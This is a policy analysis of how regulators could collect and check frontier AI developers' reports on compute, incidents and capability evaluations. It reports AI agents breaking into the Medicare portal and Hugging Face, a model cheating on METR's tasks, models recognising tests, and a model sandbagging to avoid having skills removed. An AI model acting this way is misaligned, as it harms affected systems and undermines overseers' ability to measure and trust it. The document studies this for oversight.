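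Whether a company reaches the limit depends on what counts as one cluster. The rule identified clusters by the fast connections between chips, but companies can now train one model across several buildings, so the definition would need regular revision. As chips improve, it also takes fewer of them to reach the limit. If a new chip is two and a half times as fast, 40,000 of them match 100,000 of the old ones. For a periodic report, it would be simpler to add up all the chips a company controls, wherever they are and however they are connected.

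### The FRONTIER Act's three classes

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, adds measures of company size to the compute threshold. The monetary amounts are totals over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month.

| Class | Training compute of at least one model | Gross revenue | AI development spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
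| Large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The specimen provider's model A took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the provider is a frontier developer. If each chip-hour costs $2, its 508 million chip-hours of training and research cost about $1 billion a quarter, so it would reach the spending minimum for a large developer in one quarter. At that rate, it would spend about $12 billion over three years, excluding salaries. It would be a very large developer if its revenue over those years also exceeded $5 billion.

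The regulator can use the same arithmetic to check a company's reported spending. Multiplying chip-hours by a market price gives a minimum for development spending, so a company that reports 508 million research hours can't plausibly claim to have spent $200 million. Changing its accounting won't help, because the bill counts the spending however the company treats it for tax or in its financial reports. Deciding what counts as development is harder. The definition covers training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but doesn't mention serving customers, so a company close to the threshold would want to classify as many chips as possible as serving customers.

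A company falls into a class only if it meets every condition in that row. If the specimen provider had stopped training model A 10% earlier, at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and trained nothing larger, it would be in none of the classes, whatever it earned or spent. A laboratory that spent $5 billion in three years but sold nothing would remain in the lowest class. It wouldn't have to submit the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, even though it used its models only internally.

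A company's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, which should prevent it from splitting itself up to stay below the thresholds. But the bill defines affiliates only as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and adding "directly or" would correct it.

The Under Secretary who administers the law may only raise the thresholds. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review them and publish a decision on whether to raise them. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after publication. The review must consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The Under Secretary could perhaps repeal an earlier increase, but only Congress could set a value below 10^26.

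The restriction exists to assure small companies that an official can't extend the law to them, and to let investors plan. But it also prevents a quick response if a cheaper training method appears. The EU AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold without a new law, but according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to any change as of April.

### Companies or models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the developer instead of the model. The argument is strong for periodic reports because they cover all of a company's chips, security and internal use, none of which belongs to one model. A company rarely moves in and out of a size class, so the regulator gets an unbroken series of reports. Distilling a model or relying more on inference doesn't change the company's class. Auditors, tax authorities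 and investors also want accurate revenue and spending figures for their own purposes, while hardly anyone outside the company needs its total training FLOP.

An objection to thresholds based on company size is that size is a poor guide to danger. A small company may develop a specialised biological model or adapt a powerful model whose weights are public. Large companies also spend billions on AI for recommending videos or steering cars, so a test based only on spending would cover firms whose models pose little catastrophic risk.

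Thresholds set in money also drift. If better algorithms halve the cost of reaching a given ability every year, an ability that costs $1 billion to reach today will cost $125 million in three years, and cheaper chips would reduce that further. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million. If prices fell by 40%, the same run would cost about $95 million, and the bill would not have covered the model.

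A regulator who wants regular compute reports should use company size to decide who files them, and training compute to decide which models need a separate notice. Meeting any one of the conditions should be enough. The policy framework behind Anthropic's bill takes this approach to its financial conditions, accepting either AI revenue or research spending, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers. The FRONTIER Act requires both, so it would leave that laboratory out.

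### Splitting work to stay below the line

Drawing on Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by adding later training to the original total, but it doesn't cover extra inference because that adds no training compute.

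When two companies share the training of a model, it may also be unclear whether either has to give notice. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another continues with 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.19 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. The second company used only 32%, so it isn't clear that either company has to give notice. However, the one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission could disregard the formal split between companies with the same owner.

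When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, the larger model's own training doesn't count towards the smaller model's total, as explained earlier. However, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines as including the original model's compute when deciding whether a smaller variant is a general-purpose model. If both readings are right, a distilled model is subject to the Act's basic duties but can avoid the stricter ones for systemic risk.

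Banks have long dealt with this kind of avoidance. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers respond by dividing a larger sum into several deposits. Banks must therefore add up a customer's cash transactions over a day. Splitting transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, has been a crime since 1986, even if the money is legal. It has long been one of the most common reasons banks file suspicious activity reports.

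The ban on structuring, or splitting deposits to avoid a report, caught many people whose money was legal. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed 278 structuring investigations by the US tax authority and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. A small business might have deposited $9,000 at a time because its insurance covered no more than that. These figures cover only detected cases, so they don't measure how much structuring goes undetected.

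AI regulators could apply the adding-up rule to all the training that leads to one finished model, including training done by affiliates and suppliers. They could also forbid companies from splitting a run to avoid a report. They should ask a company for an explanation before accusing it, because companies have ordinary reasons to stop a run below the threshold, such as a fixed budget or a disappointing result.

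Only a few companies carry out very large training runs, so an official could ask about each one, whereas banks need software to find suspicious deposits among millions. A law could require a one-line entry for every run above a tenth of the threshold. Under an American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the report would then include model B, at 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and any run that ended suspiciously just below the threshold.

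The cash threshold has stayed at $10,000 since the early 1970s, while inflation has removed roughly seven eighths of its value, so banks now report much smaller transactions in real terms. A fixed compute threshold instead becomes looser over time, and far more quickly, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same number of FLOP.

### How much changes between reports

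If a measure doubles every *d* months, then between reports that are *m* months apart it grows by a factor of

*growth = 2^(m ÷ d)*

A measure of capability that doubled every four months would grow 1.7-fold in a quarter, 2.8-fold in six months, eightfold in a year and 64-fold in the two years between the FRONTIER Act's threshold reviews. Training compute for the largest models doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so it grows about 1.4-fold in a quarter and fourfold in a year.

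The time allowed for filing makes the figures older still. Under New York's timetable, figures for the end of September can arrive as late as 30 October, and those for the end of December as late as 30 January. On 29 January the regulator's latest figure is four months old, and the measure has doubled since. To be warned before a model reaches a dangerous level, the regulator must therefore set the warning threshold at half that level. With yearly reports and the same filing time, the threshold would have to be about a tenth of the dangerous level, and most warnings would concern models far below that level.

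Real progress isn't this smooth, and the items in a report change at different speeds. The specimen provider's chip count grew by only 14% in its quarter, so a half-yearly chip count might be enough. Test results and internal use need more frequent reports. A growth trigger would help by requiring a company to file early if a listed measure had risen by 50% since its last report. A measure that doubles every four months would rise that much in about ten weeks. In a slower period, the company would file on the normal date.

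### Five events that could require a report

A trigger works only if someone notices the event and knows when the time limit for reporting starts. The regulator also needs a way to deal with false alarms, or companies will report either far too much or as little as they can.

| Event | Who is likely to notice | When the clock should start | What to do about false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run reaches a set amount of compute | Provider, while planning; compute provider, from its bills | When the provider commits the chips to the run | Provider withdraws the notice if it cancels the run |
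| A model reaches a set level of capability | Provider's testing team | At the first result above the level | Repeat the test within a fixed time, then confirm or withdraw |
| Reconciliation leaves a large residual | Regulator, after the quarter's bills arrive | When the regulator sends its question | Provider explains the gap from its records |
| Staff start using a new model | Provider | On the first day of use for real work | Exempt small trials |
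| An incident | Provider, victim or outside researcher | When someone at the provider has good reason to believe it happened | File a short report and correct it later |

The EU has the most developed compute trigger. Its two-week notice period can start while the provider is still planning the run, since companies must reserve chips for large runs well in advance, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The trigger should also allow for error. If an estimate may be 30% too low by the Commission's measure, a provider would have to give notice at an estimated 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP to catch every run that actually exceeds 10^25. Some of those notices would prove unnecessary, but the provider can withdraw one with a single email.

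A capability trigger comes closer to what the regulator cares about, if the tests are good enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues against using evaluations as the main threshold because they can't cover every risk from an advanced system. This objection is weaker when evaluations are only an additional trigger. A more practical problem is that a company can avoid the trigger by not running the test, so the law would have to fix a testing schedule, such as the 90 days Charnock and colleagues suggest for fresh scores.

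The regulator is the one who notices a residual, often more than a month after the work took place. The provider may not know about it until the regulator asks, so its time to respond should start then. The Commerce rule's seven days for explaining an unclear answer would be a reasonable model for simple differences, such as those caused by a supplier's billing dates. If the provider can't explain the residual in that time, the regulator can ask for the job logs.

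It is hard to define what counts as a new internal use. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving an outside party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Copying that exemption for internal use would be a mistake, because using a model to write code for the next one is development, and it is among the uses a regulator most wants to know about. Exempting only evaluation would be safer. The specimen provider started using model A on 20 September, so under a 15-day rule the regulator would have heard by 5 October instead of the end of the month.

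Incidents are the only one of the five events that outsiders regularly discover first. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The FRONTIER Act would also let members of the public report incidents confidentially. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report but could choose which of the public's reports to review, which limits the work that mistaken or malicious reports can create.

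### 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so that people in danger can get help. The developer would have 72 hours to report any critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. New York also allows 72 hours for most incidents, while California allows 15 days.

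After 72 hours, a company can usually say which model was involved and what it has shut down, but it may not know how the model got out or what else it did. After 15 days it can give a much better account, though other victims may have gone two weeks without a warning. A law could require a few lines within 72 hours and a full report within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by allowing developers to amend their reports, but it sets no deadline for a full report.

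The start of the period matters as much as its length. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could investigate for a month and argue that it discovered the incident only at the end. The FRONTIER Act's wording makes this harder, because a reasonable belief comes before a finished investigation. But it doesn't specify whose belief counts. If an engineer recognises a break-in on Monday and the legal department hears on Friday, the law should start the period on Monday, though the company will want to start it on Friday.

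### The Medicare portal

An Australian case from 2026 shows that a deadline can achieve little by itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and messages that the Australian government released in parliament. All dates are in Australian time.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent in internal use was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

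OpenAI's email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later, on 11 September, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI had no legal duty to notify Australia. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it. If a deadline had run from 12 August, Services Australia would have been notified by 13 August under a 24-hour rule, by 15 August under a 72-hour rule and by 27 August under California's 15-day rule. The actual notice came 29 days after 12 August, so even the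 15-day rule would have brought it two weeks sooner.

But the break-in had gone unreported for 54 days by then, and no deadline that starts with discovery would have shortened that time. Quarterly reporting would not have disclosed it sooner either. On New York's timetable, the second-quarter report would have been due on 30 July, before OpenAI says it knew of the breach, and the next one on 30 October, seven weeks after the email.

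To shorten the 54 days, a law would have to require companies to look for incidents. If OpenAI had been required to review each week's agent activity within the following week, and had recognised the break-in, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward to about 1 July. With billions of runs to review, software would have to do most of the searching, and it would miss some incidents and flag many harmless runs. A company could reasonably start with agents that, like the one in this case, have internet access and weaker safeguards than public models.

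The event must also fall within the law's definition, and the FRONTIER Act probably would not have covered this one. Nobody took a model's weights, and the breach caused far less harm than the bill counts as a catastrophic risk. The bill also covers "loss of control" of a model but doesn't define it, so OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it could have stopped the agent at any time. Even if the bill had applied, OpenAI would have reported to the US Commerce Department, and the bill's incident provisions would not have required anyone to tell the agency whose website the agent had entered.

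On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the case. He said legislation planned for 2027 would require companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The recommendation on reporting was only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A bill that follows it would still have to define the reportable incidents, specify whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting period, and give companies a contact who reads reports even at night and at weekends.

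## Checking reports of what a model can do

Line 6 of the specimen report states that model A solves 62% of a set of cyber-attack tasks, up from 48% for its predecessor. Meters and suppliers' bills can't confirm these figures, so an inspector has to repeat the test or go through its records. Either way, the inspector needs to know exactly what the provider did.

### A complete entry

The table shows what the provider would have to add to line 6. The figures are again invented.

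| Item | The provider's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, saved copy of 12 September, identified by its hash; safeguards against cyber requests switched off |
| Test set | 200 unpublished cyber-attack tasks, version 2.1 |
| Tools and scaffolding | Command line and code interpreter, no internet; the same agent software that the provider's engineers use |
| Compute per task | At most 5 million tokens per attempt; 2 million on average |
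| Attempts | Five per task; the main score counts only the first |
| Scoring rule | A task counts as solved if the model obtains a hidden password. Nine first attempts got it by exploiting a fault in the test software and count as failures |
| Result | 124 of 200 tasks, or 62% (95% interval: 55% to 69%); 156 tasks, or 78%, within five attempts |
| Comparison | Predecessor, tested again in the same week under the same conditions: 96 of 200, or 48% |
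| Records | Full transcripts of all attempts, with the hashes sent to the regulator |

A model by itself only produces text. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software that gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes and controls how much of its earlier work stays in its input.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can often keep trying. The 62% figure is closer to what an ordinary user would experience, while someone who can run the model all night should expect closer to 78%.

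The interval comes from the usual formula for a proportion *p* measured on *n* tasks:

*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

With 200 tasks, the standard error of the model's score is 3.4 percentage points, and the 14-point improvement over its predecessor is 2.8 times the standard error of the improvement. With 50 tasks, the score's standard error would be 6.9 points, and the improvement would be only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck.

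Regulators could base such a form on STREAM, a standard for the information companies should share about their evaluations. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, contributed to it (METR, 2025). So far, STREAM concentrates on chemical and biological risks.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which tasks the set contains. Two results from 2026 show that the provider's choices about the harness and scoring can have much larger effects.

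### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists two main scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the model OpenAI released in September. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and it scores higher if it takes few actions compared with people. ARC Prize set the human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play. The test measures how efficiently a model learns something new, an ability that would help with many dangerous tasks, though it is not dangerous in itself.

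ARC Prize tests every company's models with the same standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

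These are the best of six results on each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort on both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so choosing the best result explains little of the gap. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

A regulator has uses for both scores, because the standard harness is better for comparing companies and the adapter is better for finding out what a customer could get the model to do. ARC Prize now publishes both and labels them, which is necessary because news outlets have mixed them up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes many outlets, including TNW, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but on the standard harness it was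 about eight times Sol's.

A provider could create the same false impression by changing the harness between quarters, or hide an improvement by changing it back, even if both reported scores were accurate.

### 11, 71 or over 270 hours

METR's "time horizon" measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR hired programmers and timed them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, one task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, takes a person about eight hours.

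METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon is not how long the model itself can keep running.

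The 50% success threshold is a choice, and a stricter one gives a much shorter time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates for the best public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% success and about an hour and a half at 80%.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

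METR usually counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating raises the estimate to 71 hours, but it also removes all of METR's data on several of the most informative long tasks. The interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

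METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Whether a law with a trigger at a horizon of 40 hours applied to Sol would have depended on a scoring rule that the legislature had probably never discussed.

Counting cheating as failure probably understates what a model can do, since a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task without cheating. In a cyber-attack test, breaking into the test software is itself evidence of the ability being tested. It would be best to report the result three ways, with cheating runs counted as failures, left out, and counted as successes. For the specimen, which had nine such runs, the results are 62%, 65% and 66.5%, so the choice makes little difference there.

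Someone also has to check the runs for cheating. Metavert cites METR's finding that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours proved illegitimate on review. An inspector can't find these cases from the scores alone, so the entry includes transcripts.

### Getting the best out of a model

It is much easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. A low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough or used unsuitable software. The effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation.

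OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case of weak elicitation. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later results for Astra were consistent with OpenAI's finding.

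OpenAI investigated because the score was embarrassingly low. A company whose model did surprisingly badly on a bioweapons test would have little reason to investigate, and would probably be pleased to report the result. Using an independent tester does not automatically solve this problem. ARC Prize is independent and knows its own test better than anyone, yet its deliberately simple harness produced a third of the score OpenAI obtained.

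A regulator can require providers to use at least the same tools and effort in safety tests as in the tests they advertise. It can also ask for results at several levels of compute. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the three higher levels, so the gains had begun to shrink. If a score is still rising steeply at the highest level tested, the inspector should treat it as a minimum for what the model can do. This check isn't fully reliable, because scores don't always rise with effort. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but 17.5% with low effort.

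Outside testers need the same help. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably one without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning and a setup guide for its own harness. Without a railfree version, a tester may measure how often the model refuses instead of what it can do.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also do badly on purpose. To do this selectively, it has to recognise when someone is testing it.

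In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

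Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. On the other hand, the researchers asked the question outright, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. But METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed "substantial situational awareness".

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and let them find a document stating that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The situation was artificial and the model is old, but the result is still a warning for regulation, because a law that restricts models with high scores creates a similar situation in practice.

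One way to check whether a model is hiding an ability is to train it briefly on correct solutions. If a handful of examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) on models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A few good examples often restored the ability. Nobody knows whether the method would work as well on a model that hid an ability without being deliberately trained to.

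Testers can also build tasks from real work sessions, which are harder for the model to distinguish from real use. They can read the model's private reasoning too, but it is useful evidence only if the company hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training.

METR found Sol's misbehaviour reassuring because it was so easy to see. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary evaluation before release. So a quarter without reported cheating is not necessarily good news for a regulator.

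### Tests that wear out

Tests meant to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Scores rose from about 20% to the top of the scale in fifteen months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, offers a way to continue a series when this happens. It puts the capability of each model, *C*, and the difficulty of each test, *D*, on the same scale:

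*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))*

The factor *a* describes how sharply scores on a test rise with capability. If *a* is 1, a model that improves from *C* = *D* to *C* = *D* + 1 goes from 50% to 73%. Improving from *D* + 4 to *D* + 5 raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, which random error could easily hide. When models score this high, the regulator needs a harder test. As long as some models have taken both tests, the method can place the old and new results on one scale. The regulator still needs the separate scores, because a model can improve at biology and get worse at something else, and a single number for capability would not show this.

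Other tests contain mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined from a widely used multiple-choice test. A score on that part of the test is therefore a poor measure of what a model knows about viruses. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, has corrected errors in its answer keys and changed a coding test so that slow but correct programs no longer count as failures.

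Correcting a test is worthwhile, but it makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. In early September, Artificial Analysis put Astra four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* puts the lead at six points, probably because the tests changed rather than the models. A provider that corrects a test should therefore retest its previous model and report both models' scores on the old and new versions for that quarter.

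### Models that only the company uses

The best model a company has may not appear in any public test. METR's estimate for the best public models in early 2026 was 12 hours, but it judged that companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more, as Metavert reports. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it used internally and had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

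Leaving out recent internal models can change the conclusion as well as the latest score. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in a blog post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that including them raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold.

The regulator should therefore ask for scores for the most capable model in use, released or not. A provider could omit the model from the report, but its staff's use of it would leave traces. OpenAI has published a chart of how much its researchers spend on AI agents each day. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noticed that the median rose steeply, from around $150 in late July to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that became Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The guess may be wrong, but a regulator with monthly figures for internal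 inference could have asked OpenAI in August about the rise.

### How much AI research AI does

Internal use matters most if the models are helping to build their successors. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such evidence in September 2026, using different measures.

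Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude, Anthropic's model, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

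Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be sampling error. But the index could also rise if employees wrote more about their agents on Slack, or if they divided the same work into smaller tasks for the agents.

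An inspector could test the ratings by drawing 400 items of work at random and having people rate them without seeing the rating model's answers. If the true share is 26%, their result should fall within about four percentage points of it 95% of the time. The inspector should also have the same people rate the February records by the same rules, because otherwise part of the rise could come from a change in the rating model.

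OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. That figure measures running time, so it doesn't show how much the agents achieved. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at their tasks, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

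These figures don't show which company has automated more of its research. A common reporting form could still be fairly simple, because OpenAI also used a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A regulator could ask every provider what share of each kind of work falls at each of Anthropic's levels. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced, and a single percentage for the whole company would hide this.

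METR examined Anthropic much more closely than is possible from either company's figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

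Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. They may have been right about some of their tasks, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, mentions research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's May 2026 review also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a simpler mistake that an inspector with the original answers can find in minutes.

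| Reported figure | Records behind it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D | Slack messages, documents, ratings by AI | Have people rate a random sample |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | Agent logs, staff numbers | Compare running times with internal inference |
| Over half of OpenAI's successful 4–8 hour tasks needed intervention | Transcripts, a classifier's labels | Read a sample, including the uncertain cases |
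| Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast | Test scores, including unreleased models | Repeat tests on saved copies of the models |
| Anthropic staff are 12 times as productive | Polls and interviews | Only that the staff gave these answers |

The public can't check much of METR's work, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help others develop AI faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from competitors, but a weaker one for withholding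 them from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report wasn't false, but it sounded considerably more certain than the company was, which a regulator reading only that version might miss. It said AI had made Anthropic's research much faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

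### Making the scores harder to fake

Repeating the test is the most direct check, and for most capabilities it is cheap. All five attempts at the specimen's 200 tasks take about two billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 at $10 per million. A government institute could do this for every large provider each quarter. It should first use the provider's harness to see whether it gets the same score, then its own harness to see whether it can get a higher one. Trying for a higher score takes skilled people and much more time. The American AI Security Act would allow the National Security Agency 30 days, which might be enough for a few important tests but probably not to search for every dangerous ability.

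If a model saw the answers during training, repeating the test won't reveal it, because the model will do just as well the second time. Sealed test sets address this problem. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its test data unpublished for this reason, and ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set for its main scores. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. A gap like this can indicate that a model has seen the public questions, although the semi-private games may just be harder.

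If a sealed test is run through the provider's servers, the provider can see the questions each time. An institute can prevent this by running the model on machines it controls, or limit the effect by replacing some of the questions each quarter and keeping the rest for comparison. Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find, so the institute should have outside experts check the questions.

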